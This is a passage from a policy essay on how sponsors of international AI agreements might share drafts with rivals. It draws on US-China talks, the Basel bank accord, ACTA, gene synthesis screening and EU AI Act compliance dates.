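| 19 November | Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen | Chinese readout promising more cooperation on AI |
| 20 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI | Television interview |

Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two sides would also discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems. They had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA, citing Reuters. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that the details of the channel were still undecided on the day of the meeting.

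The public accounts of these meetings show only that officials agreed on subjects. None of the meetings is known to have produced a joint text on AI. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, since two governments can hardly run an emergency channel without settling who calls whom and about what.

The American and Chinese accounts differ even on subjects the two sides agreed on. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also gives the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI stays under human control. The accounts are compatible, but Bessent described a specific military commitment,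 while Xinhua reported a general proposal. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* noted after the meeting that the United States had not yet published its own readout.

Terminology caused a similar problem in September. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua still used "AI" in November. In a joint document, the two governments would have had to choose a term or add a footnote, as the San Francisco signatories did.

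Leaving an understanding unwritten gives opponents in either capital no clause to attack and lets each leader describe it in words that suit his audience. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump, on the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, also told the assembled leaders that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. That position is consistent with a private understanding with Xi, which sets no rule for anyone else. But neither government can be held to wording nobody has seen, and other countries can't copy it.

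The talks are also a rough test of whether a closed agreement harms relations with the rival it excludes. The San Francisco partners signed their declaration four days before the Shenzhen meeting. Asked whether China would raise it there, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. Xi then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome, and China promised more cooperation on AI in its readout. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, but over the new American chip controls. The declaration did not stop the talks, though Xi had strong reasons to keep them going, including a trade truce due to end in January.

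### Settle the text with allies, or write it with the rival?

In June 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). OpenAI returned to the idea in September, arguing that the United States could either shape the global system or watch a fragmented one develop around it, according to Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius*. Supporters of such a coalition expect allies to agree faster and on more, and others to join later to gain access to the allies' markets and technology.

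The opposing argument is that a rule on dangerous capabilities does little if the other leading AI power ignores it, and that a rival will not adopt a text its competitors have already finished. Many analysts doubt that a global standards body could achieve much without both the American and Chinese governments, according to Reporter.gr. Amodei made a version of this argument to the UN Security Council in September. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He had also backed the coalition in June. The two positions are compatible, since allies can write detailed testing standards while all countries accept a short prohibition.

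How the refusals bear on the dispute depends on what each government was refusing.

| Text and refuser | Did the refuser have a place in the talks? | Did it accept something similar elsewhere? | Likelier objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, Britain | Yes | It endorsed the looser New Delhi text | Content |
| Paris statement, United States | Yes, under a new president | It endorsed the looser New Delhi text | Content |
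| Seoul military blueprint, China | It attended the summit | Yes, on nuclear weapons | Forum, or a different clause |
| A Coruña principles, United States and China | They attended the summit | Yes, on military decisions, if Bessent is right | Unclear |
| September call, United States | Not known | No | Content |
| September call, China | Not known | Xi uses similar language about human control | Unclear |
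| San Francisco Declaration, China | No | No | Both |

Showing the United States drafts earlier would probably have done little to prevent its refusals. It turned down texts it had helped discuss and accepted one with almost no demands. Earlier disclosure could have shown the sponsors what they would have to remove to get its agreement, but that is useful only if they are willing to remove it.

Process may matter more to China, but its record doesn't prove that either. China endorsed the general texts from Bletchley, The Hague, Paris and New Delhi. It also attended the meetings in Seoul and A Coruña, which produced more detailed texts, but didn't endorse them. An invitation was therefore not enough to secure its endorsement once the wording became specific. But these cases don't test the proposal that the main rival should help write the text, because China isn't known to have been a principal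 author of any of them.

Starting with allies has worked better for gathering support quickly than for extending it to rivals. Støre and Stubb gathered twenty countries within days, and the Political Declaration grew from one government to dozens. But the later endorsers were mostly friends of the sponsor, and no main rival that was absent at the start has yet joined any of these texts.

Sponsors can decide when to show a rival government their text by asking whether the agreement would still be worth having if the rival never signed. Allies who want to stop the theft of chip designs can do much of that work themselves, so they have good reason to settle the text in private. A promise to stop training a dangerous kind of model depends more on the rival joining, because each government fears falling behind one that keeps training. The rival should therefore see the principles of such a promise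 before the allies begin trading concessions with one another.

Suppose ten allies agree that each will report a serious AI incident within 24 hours to a new office in London. They spend three months on the wording, and one of them accepts the deadline only because it gets to appoint the office's first director. When China reads the finished text, it accepts the deadline but refuses to report to London. A telephone line between capitals would have suited everyone, but if the allies switched to one now, that ally would lose its director and the argument about the deadline would reopen. If the ten had asked China about the reporting route in the first week, they would have revealed very little and could still have written the rest without China.

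The Bletchley summit came close to this arrangement, with a general text for everyone and a practical one for a smaller group. The same division could work for military AI. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If they put Bessent's sentence about human involvement into writing, the text would cover far less than the A Coruña principles, but it would commit the United States and China, whose support REAIM has lost.

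## What happened in banking, trade and gene synthesis?

In January 1987, the United States and Britain published a joint text on bank safety that they had settled without Japan, the rival whose agreement they needed most. Japan accepted an amended version eight months later. Enough time has passed that we know the outcome of this case and of two others, a treaty on counterfeit goods and a dispute among companies that make DNA. That isn't yet true of most AI agreements.

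### Banking: two countries write, a third amends

A bank's capital is roughly the part of its funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. Holding more of it makes a bank safer but raises its costs, so banks in a country with lenient capital rules can undercut banks in a stricter one. A bank's failure can also bring down foreign banks that lent to it.

In January 1986, American regulators proposed that banks hold more capital against riskier loans. The banks protested that foreign competitors would escape the rule. The Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from the main financial powers met, had made little progress towards an international version. Tamura (2005), in *Preference Formation, Negotiations and Implementation*, describes how the Americans turned instead to the Bank of England, which was under similar pressure from Japanese banks in London and wanted to counter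 a standard emerging in the European Community. The two sides began negotiating in autumn 1986.

Japan received advance warning of the agreement but no draft. At a dinner in early December, Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told three officials from Japan's Ministry of Finance that an agreement with Britain was coming. He asked whether Japan might take part but did not describe the terms. The officials went home and began to consult their banks.

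Everyone else saw the text on 8 January 1987. In *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), the Bank of England invited comments until 16 April, fourteen weeks later, and said it hoped Japan and the other large economies would follow. The UK and US regulators had agreed on how to measure capital and risk but had not set the minimum capital banks would need, according to the joint release by the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board (1987). Japan could therefore still influence that minimum, which was the most important number.

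Japanese banks objected to the joint proposal's definition of capital, which excluded paper gains on shares. They held large amounts of shares that had risen in value, and they wanted to count 70% of those gains. When the Basel Committee met in April, the Japanese members argued against using the proposal as a starting point, but the others went ahead. American and British officials said share prices were too volatile for paper gains to count as capital, and German officials opposed any attempt to widen the definition.

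In June, Japanese officials showed a visiting American delegation that the proposed formula would rank Japan's banks well below America's, although the rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to nine Japanese banks and only one American bank. The Americans then hinted that they could accept part of the gains. By August, Japan's bankers had stopped insisting on 70%, and on 13 September the three countries agreed on 45%. That figure reflected the 50 to 60% tax the banks would have paid if they had sold the shares.

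The Basel Committee published its own proposal in December 1987 and took comments from outsiders on the full text for six months. It said the proposal reflected important minority views. But Tamura finds that the final Accord of July 1988 differed little in substance from the deal that the three largest financial powers had made in September 1987.

Under the Accord, a bank multiplies each loan by a risk weight and must hold capital equal to at least 8% of the total. Suppose a bank has lent 500 to companies, 200 to home buyers and 300 to the government of a rich country. The weights are 100%, 50% and 0%, so the weighted total is 600 and the bank needs at least 48 of capital. The 8% had no precise economic basis. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee, said its members had set it "by the seat of the pants".

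Many governments with no seat on the Committee later adopted the rule. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons, 2001) cites a 1994 survey of 129 countries, 92% of which reportedly used a similar risk-weighted approach.

Carrying out the rule was harder, especially in Japan, where the amendment that made the Accord acceptable had also made banks more fragile. Japan had fought to count paper gains on shares as capital, and those gains shrank when the Tokyo share index fell from almost 40,000 at the end of 1989 to around 19,000 for much of the early 1990s. In 1991 the investment bank Salomon Brothers estimated that the big city banks' capital ratios would average 8.4% with the index at 24,500 but only 7.4% at 18,500. When some banks began to miss the minimum, Japanese regulators changed the accounting rules to make their ratios look better.

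### Did Japan agree because of power or shared interest?

Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that American policymakers used the size of their market to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. They say the United States removed the option of keeping things as they were, and that the Accord produced no joint gains. Oatley later explained in *The Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation* that Congress wanted stricter capital rules in return for funding the International Monetary Fund (IMF) during the Latin American debt crisis, but American banks resisted any rule that didn't also apply to their foreign competitors.

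Simmons also gives the dominant financial centres the main role, but she attributes the rule's spread more to market pressure than to threats. Once New York and London have a clear standard, a bank from a country without one looks risky to the banks that deal with it, so that country's regulators have reason to copy the standard. This explains the many adopters that never sat on the Committee better than it explains the rule's origin, because Simmons assumes that the United States would keep its own rule whatever others did. American regulators had tried to act alone in 1986 and concluded that they needed similar measures abroad to overcome their own banks' resistance.

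The political scientist Ethan Kapstein gives more weight to a problem regulators shared. Each wanted a stable banking system but feared handicapping its own banks, and a common rule eased that conflict. Tamura finds some of this in Japan, where Ministry of Finance officials had long wanted stricter capital rules and used the foreign negotiations to push their banks towards them. He adds that both the officials and the banks considered the result a success in 1988. Quillin likewise disputes that Japan lost, citing its influence on the final draft and evidence that investors saw the Accord as a victory for Japanese banks.

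That satisfaction is consistent with Oatley and Nabors's argument. Japanese bankers feared that if they refused, the Americans and British would shut them out of New York and London, so they may have been pleased with the 45% and still have preferred no agreement. Their optimism also depended on share prices continuing to rise.

Power best explains why Japan negotiated, and shared interest helps explain why its officials didn't just give in to pressure. But market power alone was not enough, since the Americans had to concede the 45%. Japanese banks made more than a third of international loans in the mid-1980s, so a rule without them would have left American banks competing with them on the same terms as before.

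Publishing the joint text gave Japan a specific proposal to amend and a reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain much of Japan's consent. Corrigan could have sent the same text privately in December, and Japan's banks would have feared exclusion just as much.

The IMF (1996) attributed the Basel Committee's success partly to its small, stable membership, which let supervisors build working relationships, and to the care it took to involve the banking industry. Frontier AI has a similarly small group of producers, harm that can cross borders, and large markets that companies can't easily abandon. Unlike the sponsors of a voluntary pledge, the Basel supervisors could enforce their agreements in their own countries.

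They also had something to measure, the capital ratio, whereas AI developers have no accepted ratio that shows whether a model is safe. Even so, banks could manipulate the capital ratio. Oatley reports a Federal Reserve estimate that the securities that banks used to lower their capital requirements without lowering their risk came to over a quarter of the assets of America's ten largest banks.

### Trade: a treaty that leaked

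The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty for enforcing trademarks, copyrights and similar rights at borders, in the courts and online. The United States, the European Union and Japan negotiated it with a small group of other governments, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Morocco. China, India and Brazil did not take part. Agence Europe's *Parliament united against secrecy surrounding ACTA* (2010) dates the secret negotiations to 2007.

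Outsiders first read much of the text of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) through leaks. The draft chapter on digital copyright leaked on 21 February 2010. *Leaked ACTA text confirms suspicions*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, reports that a European Commission official nevertheless told a parliamentary committee that there was no ACTA text. In early March, Intellectual Property Watch's *New ACTA Leak Details Differences, Broadening Scope* (2010) described another leaked document comparing the American and European proposals. A fuller draft leaked later that month.

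The European Parliament took no part in the talks, but the EU couldn't join the treaty without its consent. On 10 March, Parliament passed a resolution calling for more openness, by 633 votes to 13. According to Parliament's summary, the resolution also called on the Commission to assess how the treaty would affect fundamental rights and data protection, and to stay within the EU's existing rules on counterfeiting. Pinsent Masons' *Secret copyright treaty published* reports that members threatened to go to court if the Commission didn't keep them informed.

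The ACTA negotiators released an official draft on 21 April. The campaigner James Love, quoted in Still Titled's *ACTA text released* (2010), credited Parliament's vote for the decision. But Intellectual Property Watch's *Official ACTA Text Released* (2010) notes that the negotiators had removed each country's position, which readers could already find in the version that leaked in March. Outsiders who had read the leak therefore learned little from the official draft.

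Publishing the draft ACTA text didn't win over the European Parliament either. In Greens/EFA's *ACTA* (2010), the German member Jan Philipp Albrecht welcomed the release but objected to the range of subjects still under discussion. Other members warned the Commission not to treat publication as their approval, according to Agence Europe's *Publication of draft consolidated text on ACTA does not give Parliament go-ahead* (2010).

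After a round of talks in Lucerne that summer, the parties again kept their new draft private, reportedly because one delegation refused to release it. They put a copy in a secret reading room for the European Parliament, and it apparently leaked almost at once, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *Alleged New ACTA Draft Leaked* (2010).

The critics had several complaints, and publishing a draft could resolve only some of them.

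| Complaint about ACTA | Type | Could publishing a draft resolve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders had no official text | Secrecy | Yes, and it did for a few months |
| The public couldn't see which country wanted what | Secrecy | Only if the draft included countries' positions |
| Sponsors had chosen a small group over established bodies | Membership | No |
| Enforcement might go beyond existing EU law | Substance | No, unless the draft disproved it or the parties changed it |
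| Online enforcement might harm privacy and free expression | Substance | No, unless the parties changed the terms |

EDRi's *ACTA* similarly found transparency slightly better after the April release but still objected to the treaty's proportionality, its democratic basis and its sponsors' "forum shopping" (choosing a setting that suited them).

The negotiators softened the internet provisions before finishing in late 2010. Eight countries, including the United States and Japan, signed in October 2011, and the EU and 22 of its member states followed in January 2012. There were large street protests across Europe around the time the EU signed. On 4 July 2012, the European Parliament rejected the treaty by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA needed six ratifications to take effect, and only Japan ratified it.

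By then the final text had been public for more than a year and a half. Members who voted against it had been able to read it, so objections to its substance and its membership must have mattered a good deal. But the early secrecy probably made these objections harder to answer. The Commission insisted that the treaty was compatible with EU law, but members had a reason to doubt its assurances because its official had denied in February 2010 that a text existed.

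The timing of the protests weakens the argument, which sponsors who fear early disclosure could make, that publication gave opponents two years to organise. The protests peaked around the EU's signature, 21 months after the official draft came out, and leaks had alerted campaigners before the draft's release. Keeping the text secret until 2012 would also have required the negotiators to prevent leaks, which they had repeatedly failed to do.

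ACTA resembles an AI agreement that a few governments write in the hope that others will join later. Its sponsors included some of the world's largest markets. But its rules could affect millions of internet users and many companies that had no part in the talks, so the potential opposition was far broader than for a pledge covering a few developers of frontier models. A country that stayed out of ACTA might cost foreign rights holders money, but it didn't endanger its neighbours' safety, as a country outside an AI agreement could. A voluntary AI commitment also differs in needing no parliament's consent unless legislators later turn it into law.

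### Gene synthesis: two standards in one industry

Gene synthesis companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them. In 2006 a journalist from The Guardian had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a flat in London. Such a segment is generally harmless by itself, but a skilled person might use pieces like it to rebuild a virus, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Companies therefore compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. Screening each order takes time and money, and one careless company can undermine all the others' precautions.

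A mostly German group of companies, the International Association of Synthetic Biology, spent more than a year drafting a common code. The code's chief architect was Markus Fischer of Entelechon, a small company. Stephen Maurer, a lawyer at the University of California, Berkeley, helped develop the code, so he had a stake in the dispute he describes.

In 2009, two larger companies, Geneart and DNA2.0, proposed a different approach, in which software would compare orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences. Under the association's draft, a human expert would also examine suspicious matches. An expert costs more and takes longer, which matters to a company that handles many orders and competes on price and delivery time. Two companies could also finish a short text of their own faster than they could persuade an association to drop its main safeguard.

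Maurer feared that the cheaper standard would lower the others. He called the dispute a standards war and "a race to the bottom", according to a Nature News report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

The larger companies soon brought in more of the industry. In September 2009, Geneart and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies to form the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which announced a common protocol within about two months. The consortium claimed in *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol* that its five members had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

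The association finished its code that November at a workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* (2009) lists representatives of drug companies, the US government, law enforcement and universities among those present. Entelechon and the association's four other companies promised to adopt the code. Maurer told Scientific American that he and his colleagues would now invite the whole industry to join, and that "the war will be over" if enough companies did.

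The consortium's protocol became the industry's lasting text, and EBRC counts it among the period's enduring achievements. Geneart and DNA2.0 had first suggested relying on software alone, but the consortium's members agreed to screen customers as well as sequences and to have experts review suspicious matches. The industry didn't adopt the smaller companies' text, but the consortium's protocol included their main safeguard.

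Public criticism and pressure from customers could both explain the change. A drug company that buys synthetic genes wouldn't want a supplier that had sold parts of a deadly virus to a stranger, and drug companies at the association's workshop had joined the calls for self-regulation. Maurer's warning also made it awkward for a leading company to defend the cheaper method in public. But the US government was preparing its own screening guidance and published a draft the same month, so the companies may have been trying to act before regulators did. The companies also had internal systems before 2009, as the International Gene Synthesis Consortium later testified, and the three that joined Geneart and DNA2.0 may simply have preferred expert review.

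The consortium has grown since 2009, but in a later statement on SynBioBeta the consortium still claims about 80% of world capacity. Both figures are the consortium's own. If they are roughly right, about a fifth of capacity has remained outside a standard that the largest companies adopted years ago, and someone with a dangerous order needs only one supplier outside the standard to fill it.

Gene synthesis is the closest of the three cases to frontier AI. A few private companies dominated the market, a mistake by one could harm everyone, no law required them to sign a standard, and the leading producers wrote their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be in a similar position if they launched their Standards Authority while Meta and others promoted a different standard.

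Gene synthesis is less comparable to AI in the burden on suppliers and in what customers want. Screening adds a small step to each sale, whereas a frontier developer that delays a model may lose its lead. Drug companies can also ask a supplier whether it screens orders and buy elsewhere if it doesn't. Companies that buy AI services may care about data security and reliability, but they have less reason to reject a model because it poses a small risk of catastrophe to society. Sponsors of a strict AI standard therefore can't count on customers to favour it over a rival standard that is cheaper to meet.

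### What carries over to AI

Sponsors need to know which outsider could make their text worthless, whether it is a treaty or a pledge. That outsider isn't always a competitor. It was Japan for the American and British bank regulators, the European Parliament for ACTA's negotiators, and the firms with most of the industry's capacity for the small gene synthesis companies. A sponsor of an AI standard should show that outsider the draft while the terms the outsider cares about are still open. When Japan first read the joint American and British proposal, the minimum capital ratio, later set at 8%, and the definition of capital were both still open.

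Showing the draft may not be enough to keep a party in the negotiations. The larger gene synthesis companies knew what the association was drafting and wrote a rival text anyway. Japan kept negotiating largely because its banks might have lost their business in New York and London if it had left. AI sponsors without a comparable incentive to offer are in a situation closer to the association's. They can expect a large developer to leave if it thinks it can write an easier standard and get most of the market to adopt it.

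These cases also don't support long-term secrecy. American and British officials kept the details of their talks private for about three months, with few people involved. ACTA's eleven delegations tried to do the same for years, but their drafts kept leaking. Zuckerberg's draft of the White House Accord circulated for about a week at most, so its sponsors faced a much lower risk of leaks than three companies would if they spent months writing a standards body's rules.

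## How can outsiders be heard without gaining a veto or a head start?

A rival that reads a draft early can use the time to improve the text or to damage it. It can keep requesting more rounds of comments until the sponsors' own supporters lose interest. It can write a weaker text and recruit signatories for it, as Geneart and DNA2.0 at first tried to do in gene synthesis. It can leak the clause that looks worst out of context. A developer can also train or release a model before the rule applies. Economists have measured this kind of early action, though among landowners rather than AI companies.

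### Landowners who cut their trees early

The US Endangered Species Act bars landowners from damaging habitat where an endangered species lives. Owners may still cut trees that would suit the species if none of the animals live there yet. In North Carolina, this gave owners of old pine forest a reason to cut before the red-cockaded woodpecker arrived. Guidelines from 1985 required owners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, at an estimated loss of $30,000 to $200,000 in timber income per colony.

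Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners reacted this way. They recorded which of 1,199 private forest plots with suitable trees the owners had cut between 1984 and 1990. They counted the known woodpecker colonies near each plot to estimate how likely the birds were to move in. They controlled for the age, species and value of the trees, the quality of the site and the type of owner.

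Owners with no colonies within 15 miles had a 44.1% chance of cutting a stand of 50-year-old trees. The chance was 50.9% with 171 colonies nearby, the average where the birds were most common. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger on average. Lueck and Michael think a few owners probably changed their plans a lot, since one owner in ten cutting at 40 years instead of 70 would produce that average. The effect wasn't statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles, possibly because some of those owners already had birds and couldn't legally cut.

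In Lueck and Michael's model, a landowner gains by cutting timber early if the chance of a restriction, multiplied by the income it would take away, exceeds the cost of cutting too soon. The same calculation applies to an AI developer. Suppose a new testing rule would cost a developer $40 million over two years, but models released before the rule starts are exempt for those two years. If releasing a model early would cost $10 million in lost quality, the developer gains by rushing when it thinks the rule has more than a 25% chance of taking effect. With a four-month exemption, it would save less than $7 million, so it would have no reason to rush even if the rule were certain.

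The government listed the woodpecker as endangered in 1970, so the owners in that study were responding to the chance that an existing rule would reach their land, not to a draft. Lueck and Michael cite a newspaper report of a closer parallel. In 1999, North Carolina's regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, and in a few months landowners developed 15 to 20 times as much wetland as they usually did in a year. List, Margolis and Osgood (2006), in *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, also found that owners of habitat land developed it about a year sooner after events likely to make them fear restrictions.

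Owners may be less likely to cut early when a rule threatens them less. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little early cutting in data from the 1990s. In 1992 the government had drafted guidance that halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements. News From The States says these agreements require an owner to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land, but allow the owner to remove the habitat of any additional birds after giving 60 days' notice.

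These changes didn't end the problem. Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes residents of one North Carolina town cutting down mature pines after officials said they were mapping habitat.

### Did AI developers rush to beat the AI Act?

The AI Act gave developers a similar reason to hurry. *Article 111*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of general-purpose models that reached the EU market before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027 to comply. A model released on 2 August 2025 had to comply at once. The Act had been law for a year by then, so developers knew the date well in advance. The law firm Simmons & Simmons' commentary *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* calls the extra time sensible because compliance takes significant time and effort.

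The exemption may be worth more than it seems, because developers keep improving their models after release. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) suggests that a developer can arguably keep the 2027 date if it fine-tunes an older model, but would lose it if it carried out a new large pre-training run, the main stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data. In the European Commission's working documents, a developer's changes also counted as a new model if they used more than a third of the original computing power, but the final guidelines seem to apply that test only to other companies that modify the model.

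No AI developer is known to have rushed out a model for this reason, though a company that did would have little reason to admit it. Some release dates suggest that developers did not rush. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). If OpenAI had valued the extra two years highly, it would have had a strong reason to release the model a week earlier, although the model might not have been ready. Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's 3-series models followed in November and December.

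The date also had little force at first, because the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until August 2026, and several developers complied late. The Act requires developers to publish a training-data summary by the time a model reaches the market. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published one. OpenAI put GPT-5.2 on the EU market on 11 December 2025, but the first version of its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before enforcement began. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries shortly afterwards.

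A developer that can ignore a rule for a year has little reason to rush out a release before the cut-off date, and one that can refuse a voluntary commitment has even less. Developers are more likely to rush if they expect governments to turn the text into law. The sponsors have the best opportunity to rush, because they know the cut-off date first and can schedule a release just before it.

An outsider that wins a delay may also win a larger exemption. The AI Act's duties for *high-risk* systems, such as some of those used in hiring, were due to start in August 2026. A guide to the amended *Article 111* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Most systems put on the market before those dates will fall under the duties only if their designs change significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies another 16 or 24 months to release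 systems that may never have to comply.

### What a draft can leave out

Sponsors can protect some information without keeping the whole draft secret. An outsider mainly needs to work out what joining would cost.

| Part of the text | Who should see it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: the companies and models covered | Everyone | Outsiders can tell whether the duties would apply to them |
| Thresholds and definitions | Everyone | Small changes in wording can multiply the work |
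| Duties, deadlines and penalties | Everyone | They determine most of the cost |
| Audit terms: who audits, how often, what they see and who pays | Everyone | An audit can cost more than the duty it checks |
| Security details | Home governments or an independent evaluator | An attacker could use them |
| Exact test questions | An independent evaluator | A developer could train its model to pass |
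| Fallback positions | The sponsor that holds them | Outsiders would demand them at once |

A missing definition can make the rest of a draft useless to an outsider. Suppose a developer must report every "serious incident", and each report takes 20 hours of staff time. The developer expects two reports a year, or 40 hours, if the term covers only break-ins to other organisations' computers, but 400 reports, or 8,000 hours, if it includes every attempt by a model to leave a test environment. It can't decide sensibly until it knows which definition the sponsors mean.

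Sponsors can publish a test's subject, method, pass mark and time limit while withholding the questions. Outsiders might then worry that the hidden questions favour the sponsors' models, so an evaluator whom both sides accept should check the full test. For security, Belfield suggests that a company could say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, while telling its home government which of five security levels it has reached, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation.

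While they are still bargaining, sponsors can also withhold fallback positions, such as their willingness to accept a five-day reporting deadline instead of a three-day one. But once they have promised one signatory five days, that side agreement is part of the deal, and every prospective signatory should see it.

Sponsors can also leave blank a number they haven't agreed on. American and British bank regulators left out the minimum capital ratio, and Japan could still judge the rest of their text. But sponsors gain little by removing information that has already leaked, as ACTA's negotiators did when they removed each country's position.

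### Comments without a veto

The procedures below address different ways in which consultation can go wrong. They work best in combination, but each has a cost.

| Procedure | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comment window | Endless requests for more time | Small organisations may miss it |
| Written reasons for rejected comments | Sponsors ignore objections, or outsiders repeat them | Staff time, and a record that opponents can quote |
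| Confidential previews on equal terms | One rival gets a head start | More people who could leak the text |
| No right to block | One outsider holds up everyone | The loser may walk away |
| Cut-off date for covered models | Developers rush to release | Some older models are expensive to bring into line |
| Open accession with a review date | Founders fix the rules for good | Some companies wait for the next version |
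| Participation threshold | Early signatories carry the burden alone | The agreement may never start |
| Promises conditional on rivals' promises | Each developer waits for another to move | Disputes over whether a rival has done enough |

A *fixed comment window* needs a closing date that the sponsors announce before anyone reads the draft. If they extend it for one company, they should extend it for all. Statutory periods often run to 60 days, but sponsors of a short voluntary text can reasonably choose a shorter one. The evidence for fixed windows is modest. The EU's general-purpose AI code had short windows, but its final text was still about ten weeks late, so a deadline for outsiders doesn't ensure that the drafters finish on time.

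If sponsors give written reasons for rejecting a request, the outsider who made it knows they didn't overlook it. Without reasons, companies may repeat the same objection in every round, which was a risk with the EU code. Sponsors can save time by answering similar comments together. They should also explain changes they accept, because an apparent concession to one company may raise another's costs. ISO and IEC committees respond to every comment, but that isn't evidence that replies persuade anyone to sign.

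For *confidential previews*, equal terms means every rival gets the same text on the same day and the same amount of time to question the sponsors. Separate meetings can protect trade secrets, but the EU's provider workshops drew complaints. Sponsors can avoid similar complaints by publishing a list of the changes each company requested. They shouldn't rely on secrecy for long, given how often ACTA's drafts leaked.

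To keep rivals from exchanging sensitive information during a preview, a law firm could collect the comments and remove any release dates or costs before the sponsors read them.

Sponsors that want to give outsiders *no right to block* have to say in advance who makes the final decision and by what majority. ISO and IEC do this with their voting rules, whereas a single delegation was reportedly able to keep one ACTA draft private. An outvoted party may leave, however, and if sponsors need a particular company, no voting rule can remove its power to refuse to sign.

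### Deciding who is bound, and when

A carefully chosen *cut-off date* can remove the incentive to rush out models. The simplest rule covers every model still in use when the duties begin, regardless of its release date. This works well for incident reporting, because a developer can report an incident with an old model as easily as one with a new model. It works less well for testing before training, which nobody can do retroactively. For such a duty, sponsors can set the cut-off on the day they first publish the proposal, so that developers gain nothing by releasing a model the following week.

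Sponsors may still need to make exceptions. According to Clifford Chance, the AI Act's template for training-data summaries seems to give developers of older models some leeway if information is missing or would be disproportionately hard to retrieve, but they must state and justify the gap. Sponsors could also borrow from Safe Harbor by promising early signatories a year's delay before any stricter version applies to them. Early cutting fell during the 1990s, which is consistent with that approach working, but the drop coincided with the lower acreage requirement, so it is unclear which change mattered.

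*Open accession* is fairer to latecomers if the text also has a *review date*, which gives them a chance to change the terms they signed. Two of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments late later published a safety framework, so latecomers can carry out commitments they didn't write. Four companies are too few to show that open accession causes them to do so. A review should give later signatories the same vote as founders, because otherwise the founders still control the agreement.

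A *participation threshold* protects early signatories from taking on a duty almost alone. Suppose a developer loses 5 by publishing its incident reports, mostly through bad publicity, and every other developer gains 2 from reading them. With three signatories, each would gain 4 from the other two and lose 1 overall. With four, each would gain 6 and end up 1 ahead. If the duty starts only when four have signed, a developer can sign first without risking a loss.

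The threshold also makes refusal less attractive to the developer whose signature would complete the group. Once three have signed, a fourth developer gets 1 by signing and 0 by refusing, because there will be no reports to read if the agreement never starts. A fifth developer would still rather stay out, because it gets 8 from reading the four companies' reports and only 3 if it also publishes its own. If two developers are undecided, each would prefer that the other sign fourth.

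Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, stresses that a treaty must give countries a reason to stay in, because no world government can make them comply. A threshold can provide that reason, but only if the sponsors would abandon the agreement when too few sign. In the example they would, because with only three signatories each would lose 1. If three could benefit on their own, the fourth developer would expect them to drop the threshold and go ahead with three.

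Treaties that take effect only after enough countries ratify them have had mixed results. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals required at least 11 ratifications from countries that accounted for two-thirds of global consumption, and it took effect in 1989. It also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so the threshold alone doesn't explain its success. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because it requires ratification by 44 named countries and some of them haven't ratified. Sponsors should therefore base the threshold on the number of signatories or their share of the market, and shouldn't require any particular rival to sign, because that would give the rival a veto.

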